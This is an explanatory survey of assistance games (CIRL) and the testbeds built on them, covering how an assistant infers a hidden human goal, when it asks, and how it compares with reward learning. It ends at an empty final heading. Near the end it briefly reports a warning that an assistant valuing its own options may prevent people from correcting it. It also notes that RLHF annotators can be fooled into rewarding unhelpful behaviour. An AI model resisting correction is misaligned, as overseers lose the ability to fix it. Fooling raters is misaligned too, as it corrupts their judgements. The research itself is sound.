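# Assistance-game testbeds: measuring whether an AI assistant infers a human's goal and asks when unsure

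## What an assistance game is and what a testbed built on one measures

An assistance game is a cooperative two-player game in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The assistant starts with a range of possibilities and has to narrow it down from what the human does or says, usually while already helping. Researchers use the idea as a theory of how a machine should treat a person whose wishes it cannot see. They also use it to build testbeds, which are small worlds where a volunteer or a program plays the human and the experimenter measures how much the assistant helped.

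Assistance games are motivated by the fact that people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. The paper proposes giving the machine no specific purpose, only the standing task of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Assistance games are also called CIRL, after the paper's title. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already studied a closely related model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process. An earlier conference paper of the same title by Fern and colleagues contains the core of that model, in which the assistant cannot observe the goal but can take actions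 that reduce the human's costs.

### The rules of the game

The formal game has these parts:

- S, the set of world states, which both players can see (say, where every ingredient in a kitchen stands).
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant. The two sets can differ. The R stands for "robot", the usual word in the older papers.
- Θ, the set of possible goals. Each goal θ is a setting of the reward's parameters, and only the human observes the true one.
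- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the shared reward for a pair of actions in state s when the goal is θ.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that those actions lead to state s′.
- P₀(s, θ), a prior over starting states and goals that both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

Chance draws a starting state and a goal from P₀. At every step the players act, see each other's actions and move to the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy π_H can depend on θ. The assistant's policy π_R can depend only on the history of states and actions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the pair's joint expected return as

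J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ],

where the expectation runs over goals, starting states and whatever the two players then do.

J rewards the assistant only for outcomes that are good under θ, not for knowing θ, so learning about the goal is worthwhile only to the extent that it improves the help. J has no separate reward for teaching either. Teaching the assistant takes effort from the human, and the benefit comes later through better help.

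The 2014 and 2016 versions model the human differently. Fern and colleagues include the human's policy in the problem definition as part of the environment, and they allow it to be a poor policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human as a second decision-maker who, unlike the human in the 2014 version, has a reason to choose actions partly for what the assistant will learn from them.

### Turning two players into one

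The known algorithms for finding the best pair of policies in a general cooperative game with private information take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only private information. The joint problem reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem for a single actor who cannot see part of the state. This POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| underlying states. But the reduction assumes that the two players agree on their policies before the human learns the goal, and the researchers call programming both players this way infeasible in reality.

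A simpler reduction avoids that assumption by fixing the human's behaviour in advance:

1. Write down a human model, π_H(a_H | s, θ): the probability of each human action in each state under each goal. Hold it constant.
2. Fold the goal into the state, so that the full state is the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s and never sees θ, which stays the same for the whole episode.
3. Treat the human as part of the world's dynamics. If the assistant takes action a_R, the next state is s′ with probability Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), summed over the human's possible actions. Average the reward over those actions in the same way.
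4. Treat each human action as an observation that carries evidence about θ.
5. Replace the whole history with a belief b(θ), a probability distribution over goals. The current state and this belief are all that the assistant needs in order to act optimally.

The result is an ordinary POMDP, and the policy that earns the most reward in it is the assistant's best response to that human model. Laidlaw and colleagues call it an assistance POMDP and credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with the equivalence. Fern and colleagues describe it as a set of fully observable problems, one for each goal, that all share the same states. The assistant is in one of these problems but cannot tell which.

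Fern and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete (at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory), even when each action has only one possible result. But their proof relies on a human whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and they call such cases pathological. People tend to move towards what they want, so their actions usually reveal their goals earlier.

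### How the belief moves

After each human action, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ).

Goals that made the action likely gain weight, and the others lose it. The work is all in the human model. The standard choice is a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks actions with probability

π_H(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)),

where Q is the total reward the human can expect after taking action a. The number β measures how rational the human is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the human almost always takes the best action. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from a person who settles for options that are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. Beyond that margin the derivation assumes as little as possible about the person's choices.

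Suppose an assistant believes the human wants tea with probability 0.3 and coffee with probability 0.7. The human can reach for the kettle or the coffee grinder. The kettle is worth 1 more than the grinder to someone who wants tea, and 1 less to someone who wants coffee. If the assistant assumes the human's β is 1, it expects a tea drinker to reach for the kettle with probability 0.73 and a coffee drinker to do so with probability 0.27. When the human reaches for the kettle, the weights become 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.22 for tea and 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.19 for coffee, so the belief in tea rises to about 0.54. If the assistant had assumed β = 3, the same reach would have raised it to 0.90.

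*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational human can leave the assistant unsure of the goal. In a modified version of the example, the kettle is the only sensible first move for tea, while a coffee drinker is equally happy to start with either object. As β goes to infinity, the tea drinker takes the kettle every time and the coffee drinker takes it half the time. Seeing the human take the kettle therefore raises the assistant's belief in tea from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). A belief of 0.3 rises to only 0.46, so the assistant still favours coffee, even though no other first move would have served the tea drinker better. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It comes from assuming that the human acts as if alone. A pedagogic human, who chooses actions partly to reveal the goal, can raise the belief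 above the ceiling if the assistant is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets the actions as chosen for that purpose.

### How assistance differs from reward learning

Reward learning means estimating a reward function from human feedback and then, as a separate step, maximising the estimated reward. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a reward function is fitted to predict their judgements, and the model is trained to produce outputs that this function scores highly.

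Reward learning and assistance games can infer a human's goal in the same way. Jeon and colleagues show that demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and switching the machine off all fit the Boltzmann formula and use the same Bayesian update. But reward learning finishes its estimate before the machine starts acting, whereas an assistance game uses a single policy for both learning and acting. The assistant can therefore start with the part of a job that isn't in doubt, wait for the human to do something that reveals more about the goal, or ask.

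Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the two-step arrangement as a special kind of assistance game, with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. The robot gets no new evidence during deployment, so its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ in its belief. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignores the effect on the robot's choice makes two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot infers a clear preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each instead, they would have earned only 1.00, but the robot would then have made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have given up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The robot learns as if people demonstrate whatever is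 best in the moment, but people who understand how it learns can sometimes get a better total result by demonstrating something else.

In theory, an assistant that best responds to a given human model does at least as well as one that estimates the reward first and then acts on the estimate, because estimating first is one of the policies open to it. In practice, finding the best response, or something near it, is a hard planning problem. The human model also has to resemble actual humans, because a best response to the wrong model can be worse than a crude policy that assumes less. Laidlaw and colleagues say these two obstacles had kept the approach in toy settings. They also argue that RLHF has faults, since annotators can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful behaviour and training on ratings of single responses discourages clarifying questions. An assistance game avoids relying on annotators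 by scoring the assistant on the true reward. In training, though, that reward comes through a modelled human, so errors in the human model replace errors in the learned reward. Experiments are needed to determine which errors do more damage.

### When to ask and when to guess

Research on when an assistant should ask predates assistance games. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft scheduling tool that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. It chose by expected utility, with acting worth more than holding back once the probability passed some threshold. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces current work on clarifying questions to Horvitz and to research on eliciting preferences, where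 queries carry a penalty and answers improve later decisions.

A small case shows the arithmetic. There are two possible goals. Serving the right one earns +10 and serving the wrong one −10. A question that settles the matter costs c. If the likelier goal has probability p, then

- guessing is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1);
- asking is worth 10 − c.

Asking is better when 20(1 − p) > c. The left-hand side is the question's value of information, which is the expected gain in later reward from the answer before subtracting c. With c = 1, the assistant should ask whenever p is below 0.95, so it should still ask when it is 90% sure. With c = 4, the threshold falls to 0.8. If c exceeds 10, there is no reason to ask, even when p = 0.5.

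The threshold also depends on the stakes. At c = 1, asking would stop being worthwhile at p = 0.9 if a wrong guess earned 0, and at p = 0.99 if it earned −90. An assistant whose tasks vary should therefore not use a fixed confidence level. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule. For each candidate question, the assistant takes the expected utility of acting after the answer, then subtracts the utility of acting now and the cost of asking. It asks the best question only if the result is positive.

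A question is worth less when the human's answer may be wrong. If the reply is right 90% of the time, the question is worth 4 instead of 6 at p = 0.7. At p = 0.92 it is worth nothing, because the assistant would keep its first guess whatever the reply.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common practice of choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the goal ignores reward. If two goals call for the same action, telling them apart adds no reward, however uncertain the assistant is. The paper also considers corrections, in which a human undoes or rejects something the assistant did. Suppose a wrong guess does no lasting harm and the human can fix it, which lowers the reward by d in total. Guessing is then worth 10 − (1 − p)d, and asking is better only when (1 − p)d > c.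 With c = 1 and d = 2 that never happens, since the less likely goal has a probability of at most one half. So an assistant that never asks may be acting sensibly in one environment and failing badly in another.

### The four choices behind every testbed

To build a testbed from the theory, a designer has to choose a set of goals, a human, a channel through which information reaches the assistant, and a score. An early example is the "doorman" game from Fern and colleagues, in which a user crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold. Every step requires an open door, and doors close after one time step. The assistant may open one door after each of the user's moves, and the user incurs a penalty of 1 for each door he or she has to open.

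The doorman assistant knows every goal the human might have, and there are only a handful. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that learning the set of goals itself is a harder problem, because an assistant never observes a goal directly. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while their own Minecraft building game has more than 10^400, far too many for an assistant to list them all and update the probability of each.

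The human in a testbed can be a real person or a simulated user. Fern and colleagues used both. Twelve computer science graduate students played their doorman game with an assistant that began with a Boltzmann model of them and adjusted it to their habits. Fern and colleagues then built simulated users from the behaviour they had recorded. With these users, a deeper look-ahead search raised the saving in user actions from 54% to 62%. This did not surprise them, because the search sampled from the same policy that drove the simulated users, which an assistant cannot do with real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues guard against this problem by giving the assistant a human model that differs from their user simulator.

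Environments differ in how the assistant can learn about the human's goal. The doorman assistant learns only by watching. Fern and colleagues thought their framework could handle questions with a little look-ahead, but their experiments included none. Other environments let the human send messages, answer questions or correct mistakes. An environment without questions can test goal inference but not whether the assistant asks when unsure.

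Raw reward is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In the doorman game, the two versions of the assistant saved the students 55% and 51% of their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because the user always had to open the first door. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) sets a stricter standard called "assistance regret", which is the gap between what the pair earned over repeated rounds and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight. The scoring also determines which behaviour is rewarded. The doorman assistant lost no more reward by opening the wrong door than by doing nothing, so it always opened one. Its 55% saving is decent evidence that it inferred the goal, but we can't tell from it whether the assistant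 could recognise when to hold back.

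## Gridworlds, recipes and block shapes: small games in which the human can teach

In the doorman game, the assistant inferred what it could from whatever steps its users took. Four small testbeds study what changes when the human can teach the assistant. All four are simple enough that researchers could compute good joint strategies for the human and assistant, or train towards them, and measure how much teaching helps when the assistant expects it.

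### A robot that learns from one demonstration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their theory on a navigation task. The map is a grid with 3 or 10 fixed points, whose positions both players know. Each point makes the cells around it better or worse, and θ holds one number between −1 and 1 for each point. In the first half of the game, the human starts in the middle of the map and moves while the robot watches. In the second half, the robot starts from a random position and acts alone.

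The robot learns by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. An expert who tries only to collect as much reward as possible walks straight to the best cell and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond that cell's location. The human can teach the robot more by also visiting the second-best area, although the human collects less reward that way.

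To generate such lessons, the researchers had a simulated human choose the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

φ(τ) records how much the path passes near each point, and φ_θ is the average value of φ the robot would expect from someone with goal θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty for misleading the robot, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to avoid misleading it.

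The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random goals. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot would have collected if it had known θ minus the reward it did collect. Instructive demonstrations led to less regret than expert ones, and the robot's estimate matched the true reward more closely on two other measures (F > 962 and p < .0001 in every case). The advantage was therefore very reliable, but these statistics don't measure how much reward it was worth.

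In the paperclip example from the same paper, the range of θ in which teaching helps can be calculated exactly. If the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is worth 92(1 − θ). If the human makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 51 whatever θ is. Making one of each is better than making two staples once θ passes 41/92 (about 0.446), and by symmetry it is better than making two paperclips until θ reaches 51/92 (about 0.554). A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only at θ = 0.5 exactly.

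The researchers also varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many goals lead to the same path, and the human has no way to show which one is intended. No people took part in the experiments, and the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was running, which real users rarely do.

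### Cooking without talking

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved from demonstrations to working side by side. A human and a robot prepare a meal, and in each round each adds one unit of an ingredient or waits. They earn 1 if they make the dish the human wanted and 0 otherwise. The robot initially considers every recipe equally likely, and the human can't tell the robot which one is right.

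The first obstacle was computation. In the standard reduction to a POMDP, the planner chooses an action for the robot and a rule that specifies what the human would do under every possible goal. That makes |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| options per step. With three ingredients, each player has four moves, so four recipes give 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 options.

Malik and colleagues noticed that most of these rules are not worth considering. A plan for the robot already specifies how it will respond to each human action, and the human knows the goal. The planner can therefore work out the human's best action under each goal and discard the rest. Their modified Bellman update, the step that calculates a plan's value from the values of what follows it, is

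α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. The state s includes the goal, and the plan σ means "take a_R now, then follow plan v(a_H) once the human has done a_H". Only the robot's own actions remain to choose from, four instead of 1,024, and the researchers prove that the result is still optimal. The maximum can also give way to a Boltzmann-weighted average, so that the modelled human makes mistakes but still takes the robot's response into account.

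With two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory at four. The modified method took 0.07 seconds for two recipes, 0.11 for three and 0.31 for six. Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

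Fast solutions made it possible to study how an optimal human-robot pair behaves. Suppose the dish is either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with meat. A human who acts as if alone might begin with any ingredient for soup, and with meat or bread for a sandwich, so the robot learns little from seeing bread. In the optimal pair, the human adds tomatoes for soup and does nothing for a sandwich. Waiting would be a poor move for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that the human wants a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. If the game lasts two rounds, the pair can still finish the sandwich, which needs only three of the four available moves.

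The optimal pair made the right dish every time in the three-ingredient kitchen, however many recipes there were. A pair built on ordinary IRL, in which the human acted as if alone and the robot assumed the human was doing so, failed in up to half of the games.

Malik and colleagues then tested mismatched partners with four recipes. A *literal* human acts as if alone, and a literal assistant assumes the human is acting this way. The table gives the share of games that ended with the right dish.

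| Human's actual behaviour | Pragmatic assistant expecting a rational human | Pragmatic assistant expecting a Boltzmann-rational human | Literal assistant expecting a rational human | Literal assistant expecting a Boltzmann-rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic, Boltzmann-rational | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
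| Literal, Boltzmann-rational | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behaviour matters far more than the assistant's assumptions. A rational teacher got the right dish every time even from a literal assistant, provided the assistant expected a rational human. Small differences between columns probably mean little. With a rational literal human, the pragmatic assistant scored 0.74, while the assistant designed for that human scored 0.70. No other assistant should outscore a true best response except by chance or because of approximation.

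A pilot study examined whether people teach like this. Twelve volunteers played a two-round version with both kinds of assistant, one game at each of four difficulty levels. The pragmatic assistant did better overall, but not significantly (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but that comparison includes only 12 games per assistant. Ten of the twelve volunteers preferred it. The researchers call the study very preliminary. They had also told the volunteers that one robot was a "student" expecting to be taught and the other an "observer", so the pilot doesn't show whether people teach unprompted. Many volunteers, however, described behaving much the same with both. One picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

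### Asking by walking into view

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together on a shared reward, without specifying a human model. They gave the goal to only one network, called the principal, and later put a person in its place. The players had no message channel, so they could communicate only through their movements.

In the basic game, the two players have ten steps on a 5×5 grid containing ten objects of two kinds. Either player collects an object by stepping on it, for +1 if it is the kind the principal wants and −1 if it isn't. A principal trained to play alone scored 4.0. With the assistant the pair scored 4.6, and with an assistant that could see the goal they scored 4.9. The benefit was much larger when each of the principal's moves deducted 0.4 points. The principal then scored 1.2 alone and the pair scored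 3.6, of which the assistant collected 3.2. The assistant could infer the goal even from the principal staying still. With a version of the assistant that had no memory, the pair scored only 2.0.

When the researchers limited each player's view to adjacent cells, the assistant learned to walk beside the principal until the principal did something that gave evidence of the goal, and then went off to collect by itself. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a more active way to gather evidence, in which the assistant changes the human's surroundings, for instance by choosing which doors of a maze to unlock, so that the human's route reveals more about the goal.

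Woodward and colleagues set up one game specifically to see whether questions would appear. It has a small L-shaped grid with a single object. In half of the episodes the assistant can see whether the object is worth collecting, and each move costs the principal 0.1, so it would be wasteful for the principal to volunteer the answer every time. The trained pairs settled on an exchange:

1. An assistant that can't tell whether to collect the object moves into the principal's field of view.
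2. The principal moves until it can see the object.
3. The principal takes one more step towards the object if it is worth collecting, and otherwise stays put.
4. The assistant collects the object or leaves it.

The pairs averaged 0.4, with 0.5 from the assistant and −0.1 from the principal. If half the objects are worth collecting, guessing scores zero on average and the assistant could have scored at most 0.5, so asking was clearly right by the ask-or-guess calculation. This is the only one of the four testbeds that tests question-asking as well as goal inference. But there were only eight possible tasks, and the researchers tested the pairs on the same eight. The question also depended on timing. In one episode, an assistant that already knew the object was bad wandered into view late, and the principal didn't respond.

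In the final experiment the players saw images of the grid, and ten people unfamiliar with the research took the principal's place. Each person played 20 games alone and 20 with one of ten trained assistants. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with help, a significant improvement, but a trained principal and its assistant scored 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant went after the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games, people and their assistants scored 4.7, about the same as the trained pairs. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants coordinated well with people once they had the right goal, and that the shortfall came from misreading people. Participants had a reason to teach, because the instructions told them that the assistant had to learn the fruit from them.

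Training on images was unreliable. With the method from the earlier experiments, 75% of runs collapsed before the end. A new method, which gave the two networks a shared estimate of how well the game was going, reduced that to 64%. The researchers valued it partly because its failures came sooner, after 5.6 hours on average instead of 9.7, which wasted less time. In the restricted-view game, each pair that completed training always took its first step in one particular direction, but that direction differed between training runs. A person meeting such an assistant cannot know its habits. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

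### Two block shapes and the inference ceiling

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's game, a human and an assistant take turns placing four toy blocks. The human wants one of two shapes. Both begin with one block on top of another, so the first two moves don't show which shape the human wants. An L needs one of the remaining blocks on top and the other at the side, in either order. The other shape needs both at the side. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

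Let b be the assistant's belief in the side shape when the human places the third block. A side block is like the kettle in the tea-and-coffee example: it is the only good move for the side shape and one of two equally good moves for the L. The same inference ceiling therefore applies, and a literal assistant that sees a side block raises its belief to at most

b′ = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

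With b = 0.3, b′ is about 0.46. A second side block therefore has an expected value of 2b′ = 0.92, and a block on top has an expected value of 2(1 − b′) = 1.08, so the assistant puts the block on top and completes an L.

If the human anticipates this and places the third block on top, the literal assistant becomes certain that the goal is the L, because it assumes nobody who wanted the side shape would do that. It then finishes the L with a side block. A human who wants the side shape gets an L either way. The same happens at every b below 1/3, where the ceiling is below one half.

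Suppose k first moves are equally good for the human's goal, and all of them are also among the m equally good first moves for a rival goal. If the literal assistant starts with belief b in the human's goal, one of the shared moves can raise that belief to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). A shared move is therefore more informative when the rival goal has more equally good first moves. If k = m, the belief does not change. If k = 1 and m = 3, a belief of 0.3 rises to 0.56, which is enough for the assistant to choose correctly.

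To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up four levels of reasoning:

- H0 is a human who acts as if alone.
- R1 is a literal assistant. It interprets the human as H0 and chooses its reply with some Boltzmann noise.
- H2 is a pedagogic human, who predicts how R1 would reply to each possible move and picks the move with the best joint result.
- R3 is a pragmatic assistant, which interprets the human as H2.

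Only R3 acts in the real game. It uses the other three as models to reason with.

With b still at 0.3 and R1's β set to 1, R1 adds another side block with probability 0.46 after the human places a side block, and another top block with probability 0.12 after the human places a top block. For a human who wants the side shape, opening at the side is worth 2 × 0.46 = 0.92, and opening on top is worth −2 × 0.12 = −0.24. For a human who wants the L, opening at the side is worth 2 × 0.54 = 1.08, and opening on top is worth 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. H2 therefore opens at the side for the side shape and on top for the L. R3 can identify the goal from a single block, so it completes the right shape whatever its prior.

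This depends on R1's noise. If R1 always gave its best reply, it would build the L whichever opening H2 chose, so both openings would be worth the same under each goal and H2 would have no reason to prefer one. A little noise breaks the tie, and a perfectly rational H2 acts on even a tiny advantage, but a less rational one may not. If H2's β is 1, R3's belief after a side block is only 0.49 by the same formulas, and R3 still builds the wrong shape. At β = 2 the belief reaches 0.66. When b is below 1/3, the human's β has to grow exponentially as R1 becomes less noisy.

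Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that R3 and H2 are an optimal pair under three conditions. Each goal must have best signals that no other goal shares, so there can't be more goals than human actions. The human must lose nothing by signalling, which rules out the paperclip game, where the human gives up 0.02 to teach. And both players must be rational in the limit. Under these conditions, finding the solution takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal, and the algorithm checks the first two conditions before it returns an answer. For validation, the researchers calculated beliefs in the two-shape game, with no human participants.

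### When the human is not teaching

A pragmatic assistant can misread people who aren't trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether that is worse than the opposite mistake, in which a literal assistant takes a teacher at face value. They prove that it is at least as bad in every game with a shared payoff U:

U(pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant) ≥ U(pedagogic human, literal assistant) ≥ U(literal human, literal assistant) ≥ U(literal human, pragmatic assistant).

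The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic human. Second, with a literal assistant, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal human, because the teaching is meant to improve the result. Third, the literal assistant is the best response to a literal human.

Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in 2016. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. There were three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others knew that a learner would study their path and that the learner's points would be added to theirs. Milli and Dragan measured how often each assistant picked the true reward function.

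As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. With people who were teaching, the literal assistant did slightly better than the pragmatic one, but the difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic assistant did better in simulations with ideal pedagogic humans, so real teachers evidently differ from the model, even though Milli and Dragan used the model settings that best matched these same demonstrations.

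Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of people given that instruction. In a simulation with that mixture of people, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so people must also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify.

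A model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan prove it with an example in which the model that fits behaviour worse is better at inferring goals. The dataset has nine demonstrations, three of which are ambiguous between two goals. One model fits the demonstrations four times as well as the other, but it gives each goal a probability of 1/2 when a demonstration is ambiguous, so its joint probability for the three true goals is (1/2)³ = 0.125. The other model overestimates how often people with the second goal behave ambiguously, so it gives that goal a probability of 2/3. Two of the three ambiguous demonstrations do come from people with that goal, so the joint probability is (2/3)² × (1/3) = 0.148.

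Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy is the wrong focus. They argue that even when its model of the human is inaccurate, a pragmatic assistant responds more strongly to what the human does, and so gives the human more control over the outcome. Their block game can test both positions. The table shows the average reward out of 2 for each pairing when the humans are perfectly rational and the side shape is either fairly common or rare.

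| Human and assistant | Side shape wanted 30% of the time | Side shape wanted 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic human, literal assistant | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Literal human, literal assistant | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Literal human, pragmatic assistant | 1.3 | 1.05 |

At 30%, being pragmatic gains 0.6 if the human teaches and loses 0.1 if not, so it pays as long as more than one human in seven is a teacher. At 5% the possible gain is 0.1 and the possible loss 0.85, and it pays only if at least 89% of humans teach. The pragmatic assistant treats one side block as proof of the side shape, however unlikely that shape was beforehand. If 70% of people taught, as in Milli and Dragan's data, the pragmatic assistant would come out ahead only when people wanted the side shape more than about 13% of the time. (Above one third, the two assistants behave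 identically.)

The pragmatic assistant does leave both shapes within the human's reach, while the literal one can make the side shape unobtainable. But the human benefits from that control only if they know the code. A literal human who wants an L reasonably opens at the side half the time, and then gets the wrong shape. They might learn to open on top after a failure or two, whereas no amount of practice would get the side shape from the literal assistant. Neither paper tests whether people learn such a code through repeated play.

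## Kitchen environments that compare assistance with reward learning

In most of the small games above, the assistant learns and acts at the same time. Reward learning separates the two. Shah, Freire and colleagues argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that this separation rules out some useful behaviour. Their examples are set in a toy kitchen, where a robot prepares food for a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know.

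The human is simulated and follows a fixed policy that the robot knows. That makes each kitchen a POMDP, so general-purpose POMDP methods can find the robot's best response. The reward learner on the other side of the comparison is a whole class of machines, namely any that finishes learning the reward before it acts. Shah and colleagues show the assistant doing things that no machine in this class can do. This is a claim about what is possible, and it gives no estimate of how often the difference would matter to real people. (In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, the pair built on inverse reinforcement learning also learned while it cooked, so its failures don't bear on this question.)

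### Reward learning as a restricted assistance game

An active reward learner puts a fixed number of questions to the human, updates its belief after each answer, and then produces a policy for the task. Shah and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions:

- The game is *communicative*, meaning that the human's actions carry information but never change the state of the world.
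- The game has two phases. The robot first asks questions without doing any of the task, and then does the task without receiving any more information.

A reward-learning problem becomes such a game if each question is treated as a robot action and each answer as a human action. Every such game is also a reward-learning problem, because in its second phase, as in the deployment phase that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described, the robot can do no better than maximise average reward. Any advantage of assistance must therefore come from lifting one of the game's two restrictions.

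*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) models RLHF as an assistance game in which the assistant shows the human pairs of attempts at a task, and the human's only action is to pick the better attempt in each pair.

### Starting work before the human can answer

In the first kitchen, the assistant has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the human wants, and the human is out. Every pie needs dough, so the assistant makes the dough, waits for the human to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. If the human will be back too late for that, the assistant guesses the filling so that it can still finish a pie.

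Suppose dinner is in six steps, and asking, making dough, filling and baking take one step each. A robot that has to ask before it starts work needs the human back by step 3. An assistant that has already made the dough can wait until step 4. Its head start equals the number of steps that all the possible goals share, so it has none if the first move commits it to one goal.

The general version of this problem appears in work on side effects, such as a robot breaking furniture because it is rewarded only for crossing the room. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) adapt the communicative game of Shah and colleagues. In their version, the assistant learns nothing about the goal until the human reveals all of it at once, at a random time the assistant can't influence. They compare this to a restaurant that prepares for a range of possible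 orders before any customer arrives.

If the human has a fixed chance p of revealing the goal at each step, the assistant should behave until then as if its reward in state s were

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)],

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages run over the possible goals, and V*(s) is the most reward the assistant could collect from s onwards if it knew the goal. The first term is the average reward now, and the second is the ability to serve whichever goal turns out to be right. As p approaches zero the second term vanishes, and the assistant simply maximises average reward, like a reward learner that has finished its questions. The formula also replaces a POMDP with an ordinary decision problem, which is much easier to solve.

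The pie example shows how the second term works. Suppose two fillings are equally likely, the right pie earns +10, the wrong one earns −10, and γ = 0.9. Until the robot bakes a pie, the average reward is zero, so only V* matters. An empty worktop is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.3 because the robot has three steps left. Finished dough is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. An apple-filled crust is worth 9 if the human wants apple and 0 otherwise, because the robot would leave it unbaked. Its average value is 4.5. The best plan is therefore to make the dough and stop.

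Turner and colleagues also warn that an assistant may prevent people from correcting it if it shares an environment with them and values its own ability to reach many goals. Their model excludes this possibility because the assistant cannot delay the moment when the human reveals the goal.

### Asking only when the answer matters

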